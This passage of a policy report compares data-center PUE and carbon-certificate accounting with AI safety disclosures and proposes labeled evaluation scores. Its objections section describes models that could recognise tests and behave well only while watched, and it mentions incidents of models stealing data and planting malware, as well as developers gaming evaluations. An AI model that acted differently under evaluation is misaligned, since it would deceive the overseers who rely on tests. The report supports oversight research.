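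| Rewards for the figure | Customers and German law set maximum PUEs | Climate targets and advertising claims depend on it | A model below a threshold may need fewer safeguards |
| Cheap ways to improve it | Counting a UPS as computing equipment | A certificate for about $2 per megawatt-hour | Reporting one attempt instead of ten |
| What outsiders can't see | The operator's meter readings | What investors would have built anyway | How much harm a model could do |

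Companies have the most influence in AI, which has no shared definition like PUE's. Fortune (2026) points out that the companies racing to build the most powerful models also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public should know. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards lack credibility and that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", or looking safe without being safer. Still, developers don't control everything. SecureBio wrote the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, and the companies chose only the score that would raise concern.

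Companies have the least influence over the rules for certificates. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy calculates that business members of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's board have enough votes to block a rule but not to pass one.

A low PUE helps an operator win contracts, but there is little evidence that customers or investors pay more for a better AI safety score. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. If investors punished silence about misalignment, more of these companies would presumably have mentioned it. However, the sample leaves out companies that were private at the end of 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which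 write about misalignment at length.

High capability scores do bring a developer publicity, and a gap between the tested and released models has already appeared. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that in 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version.

Gaming is easy in all three cases, but it is tempting only when real improvement is harder. Until about 2014, operators could lower their PUE with inexpensive engineering that also cut their electricity bills, so PUE and actual efficiency improved together. Once they had made those improvements, moving a meter to lower the figure became more attractive. AI developers may still have some easy safety improvements to make. They also have opportunities to game safety tests, but nobody has shown that a developer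 picked a method to get a better result on one.

Outsiders lack information about energy use and about renewable energy certificates for different reasons. Data center operators have exact energy readings but mostly keep them private. The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* describes how three scholars at Vanderbilt University compared four online calculators that estimate the energy an AI task uses. For the same model, the highest estimate was 58 times the lowest. A meter reading from the company would give the actual figure. The effect of buying certificates can't be metered, because it depends on what investors would have built without the purchase.

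With AI, the developer itself may not know what its models have done. Fortune describes one incident in which AI models stole data and another in which they planted malware. Nobody detected either at the time. Outsiders often can't even tell whether a company is doing what it promised, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

The argument is therefore strongest for certificates, where Microsoft's accounts show a gap of well over a million tonnes. In AI, companies have more control over the measure and outsiders see less of what is being measured, but the rewards are less certain and the evidence of drift is limited to a few episodes. Drift is reasonable to expect and check for, but nobody has yet measured how common it is.

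### Earlier comparisons

Several researchers have compared AI oversight with other kinds of company reporting, and most drew warnings from the comparison. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) respond to the suggestion that AI audits could follow the example of ESG (environmental, social and governance) reporting. They think it a poor example because ESG covers so much, from global warming to executive pay, that a certificate risks becoming "cheap talk". They also cite evidence that car owners who can choose their emissions inspector pick a lenient one, and that credit rating agencies face similar pressures. They conclude that companies ideally should neither choose nor pay their auditors.

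ESG ratings also show what can happen without a common unit. Research by Berg and colleagues, which *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) summarizes, found that ESG raters disagree substantially about the same companies because the raters differ in scope, measurement and weighting. AI disclosures differ in the same three ways. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic doesn't, so their scopes differ. Astra's virology score depends on how one counts refusals, which is a measurement choice. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weights its four weapons tests in reaching its verdict.

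Financial auditing offers a more encouraging precedent, up to a point. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) liken an AI developer's system card to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safety measures to the internal controls that auditors examine. Accountants have shown that outsiders can review very sensitive information and report on it in a standard way. But Brundage and colleagues warn that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud and, citing Goodhart's law, that they can turn into box-ticking. Conflicts of interest have also undermined audits. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. *Auditing of AI* (2024) cites a harsher judgment by the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification".

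*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies were more involved where the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, checks were expensive and third parties could be badly hurt. All four conditions apply to advanced AI, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models. It describes how the regimes work but doesn't measure how effective they are, so it can't show that public auditors do a better job.

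Saeri and colleagues are more hopeful. In their account, climate reporting began with inconsistent voluntary statements, which researchers collected and compared. A common framework followed in 2017 and later became part of mandatory standards. They see AI risk reporting as at the start of the same process. It may well develop that way, but the dispute over hourly matching shows that companies can still argue about what a figure means long after everyone has agreed to report it.

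None of these comparisons deals with PUE, so the step from PUE to AI safety disclosures is this report's own inference. It has less support than the warnings about auditors' pay, which researchers have tested in a randomized trial.

### Objections

Defenders of PUE can fairly say that it saved a great deal of energy, since most of the early fall in the average was real. This is a good argument against abolishing company-defined figures. It suggests that the first few years of AI safety reporting could also bring real gains, even if companies game some of the figures. But it doesn't show that PUE stays useful once overhead is a small share of electricity use, as it now is at Google.

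Energy use is also metered, and emissions have a second published figure, while AI safety has no agreed unit. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) suggests using compute, the computing used to train a model, which cloud providers already meter and bill. Regulators could cap it and let developers trade permits. But Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm". Two developers could use the same amount of compute, and one could produce a model that refuses dangerous requests while the other produces one that doesn't. Christoph would therefore adjust each developer's permits according to independent evaluations, but those evaluations would still need a way to score safety.

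The lack of a unit makes the comparison less exact, and it also makes safety disclosures harder to check. A reader can subtract Microsoft's market-based emissions from its location-based emissions to see how much its purchases changed the figure. Nobody can do that with a threshold for help with biological weapons, for which Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any number. But a developer without a single number to report has to make an argument, and experts can criticize the argument's weak points, as METR did with Anthropic's.

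A more serious difference is that the worst AI harms may be rare and irreversible. An operator that finds its PUE was misleading can correct it the next year. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) points out that mature fields of risk assessment deal with disasters far smaller than human extinction. Experience is also a poor check on figures for rare disasters. Suppose one developer's models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% for the first developer (0.999¹⁰) and 90% for the second (0.99¹⁰). If someone initially thought a developer was equally likely to be either type, ten years without a catastrophe would make them only 52% sure that it was the safer one. The data center record can't show how to manage a risk like this, because bad PUE figures never had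 such consequences, but it does show that errors lasted for years even where someone could have checked them with a meter.

Unlike a chiller, a model can also respond to being tested. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's software was deliberate, but a system can learn to behave this way without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simulated evolution experiment in which the organisms came to reproduce quickly except during the tests. Ferrara argues that training can have the same effect on AI models.

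None of the four premises covers this case. A developer could choose an excellent test, gain nothing from the result and report it honestly, and the figure would still mislead. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem in 205 English hospitals. Patients thought the hospitals were cleaner during periods when inspectors visited. A familiar remedy is for inspectors to arrive unannounced, and AI testers can similarly compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary use. But a model's misbehavior may be harder to catch than Volkswagen's pollution, which a road test could measure on any trip, because the model might misbehave in only one conversation out of a million.

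Developers bear some of the risk themselves, which gives them a reason to want accurate figures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) makes a related point in favor of legal liability, which grows automatically with the risk and lets companies choose their own precautions. They are often best placed to find cheap ones. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion can spend $3 billion on a precaution that makes a trillion-dollar accident one percentage point less likely. The precaution would prevent $10 billion in damage on average, but it would save the developer only $2 billion, because the developer can lose at most $200 billion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to pay for it. Data center operators face a much more direct cost, since they pay for every kilowatt-hour of overhead, and some of them still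 gamed PUE.

Insurance could narrow this gap. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making it compulsory, so that insurers would risk their own capital if they misjudged a developer's risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance in return for regular payments from the developer. Both would give outsiders a strong reason to find out how risky a developer is, but wouldn't give them the means to do so. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers of businesses that use AI can't see which models those businesses run or whether their claimed safety controls exist.

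Finally, strict rules may lead companies to disclose less. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, found a widening gap between how much companies write about AI risk and how substantive that writing is. One possible reason it lists is the fear that specific statements could create legal liability or alarm investors. SB 53 may add to the problem by making precise promises riskier than vague ones.

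However, strict reporting rules can work. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which found that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the law required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports. Whether a rule works depends largely on what it punishes. A developer's lawyers have good reason to fear making promises about future models, but less reason to fear having to state how many attempts a model was allowed when it earned a past score. Legislators can therefore require full descriptions of results without punishing bad results.

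### Design rules and their costs

The environmental measures suggest four rules for AI safety figures, each of which has a price and a weakness.

A reported figure should have its measurement boundary stated beside it. The Green Grid did this when it added subscripts such as "L1,YM" to PUE. Trellis describes the change as a response to complaints that companies were manipulating PUE and that customers couldn't compare data centers. Readers can also use a stated boundary to see where neglect is likely. *Emissions Omissions* (Yona, 2025) argues that organizations may do too little about sources of emissions that they leave out of their accounts. The rule costs money because someone has to take the measurements. The Data Center Metrics Task Force offered four categories of measurement because many operators couldn't yet meter everything. A company can game the rule by choosing the most flattering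 category and labeling it correctly, or by dropping the label when it moves the number from a technical report to an advertisement.

Companies should also publish a second figure that they can't choose. Anyone who doubted Microsoft's market-based emissions could compare them with its location-based ones. The equivalent for AI would be a common test, with the same questions and conditions for every developer. It would suit some models badly, and someone would have to keep replacing old questions. Readers may also not know which figure to trust, a problem the NewClimate Institute raises about a proposal for companies to publish several emissions statements side by side without a clear hierarchy.

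A developer could game a common test by training its models on similar questions, or by not publishing the result. In 2024, Latitude Media reported that Amazon didn't share its location-based emissions, nine years after the Greenhouse Gas Protocol told companies to report them.

Companies should restate old results when their methods change, which Microsoft didn't do when it stopped using certain certificates. An AI developer that rewrites a threshold should apply both versions to its latest model. When it changes a test, it should run the new test on an earlier model, as Anthropic did with its virology test. Restating a threshold takes almost no effort, but repeating a test takes computing time, and the developer may no longer run the old model. A company could also choose an unusually bad year to restate, or change its methods so often that no comparison covers more than a few months.

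AI safety disclosures should also report burdens shifted elsewhere. The Green Grid supplemented PUE with a measure of water use and, according to Mission Critical, one of carbon. AI developers can shift burdens too. A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public but lets its own staff use it lowers the risk from customers but not the risk inside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that harm can arise from a model a company never releases. Similarly, a stricter filter might cut dangerous answers from 50 to 10 per 1,000 malicious requests but increase the number of ordinary biology questions blocked from 20 to 120 per 1,000. A developer that published only the first change would leave out the filter's effect on students and researchers.

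Such a list could go on indefinitely. Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) borrows a limit from sustainability reporting, where companies disclose only "material" information, meaning information that helps someone make a decision. This keeps reports short, but it is also the easiest part to game because the company usually decides what is material.

### A labeled score

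PUE-style labels would be easy to adapt to an AI evaluation. Imagine a developer that tests one model on 50 tasks related to biological weapons. It writes each score with four labels, in this order:

- the model version, which is F for the final one or H for a helpful-only one
- whether its safeguards, such as filters, are on or off
- the number of attempts at each task, where one success is enough
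- the tester, which is D for the developer or O for an outside group

| Score with labels | Tasks solved | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (F,on,1,D) | 2 of 50 | |
| 12% (F,off,1,D) | 6 of 50 | The developer switched off the filters |
| 20% (H,off,1,D) | 10 of 50 | It tested the helpful-only version |
| 44% (H,off,10,D) | 22 of 50 | It allowed ten attempts |
| 40% (H,off,10,O) | 20 of 50 | An outside group repeated the test |

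All five scores are accurate, but without labels the developer could advertise "4%" while a more cautious competitor with an identical model published "44%". Labels let a reader see that the two numbers measure different things. The 4% is relevant to an ordinary customer who asks once. The 44% is closer to what a group could do if it stole the model, stripped out its refusals and had a way to tell which attempts had worked. The outside group's 40% differs from the developer's score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

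The tester label could be more detailed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Checkers rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level and could rule out any significant deception at the highest, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

The labels would create extra work for developers. Two versions, two safeguard settings and two numbers of attempts make eight combinations to test, not counting any that outsiders repeat. The labels also leave out the model's tools, its computing time and the grading method. Adding those would make the score more precise but harder to read, and journalists would probably drop the labels.

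A developer could still game the labeled score by publishing only the 4% figure, with its correct label. It could also give the model very little time for each of its ten attempts, or hire a friendly contractor as the outside group. A regulator could prevent selective reporting by requiring every developer to publish the same combination, such as (H,off,10,O). Developers would then gain from a weak performance on those ten attempts, so the outside group would have to write the prompts and set the time limit itself.
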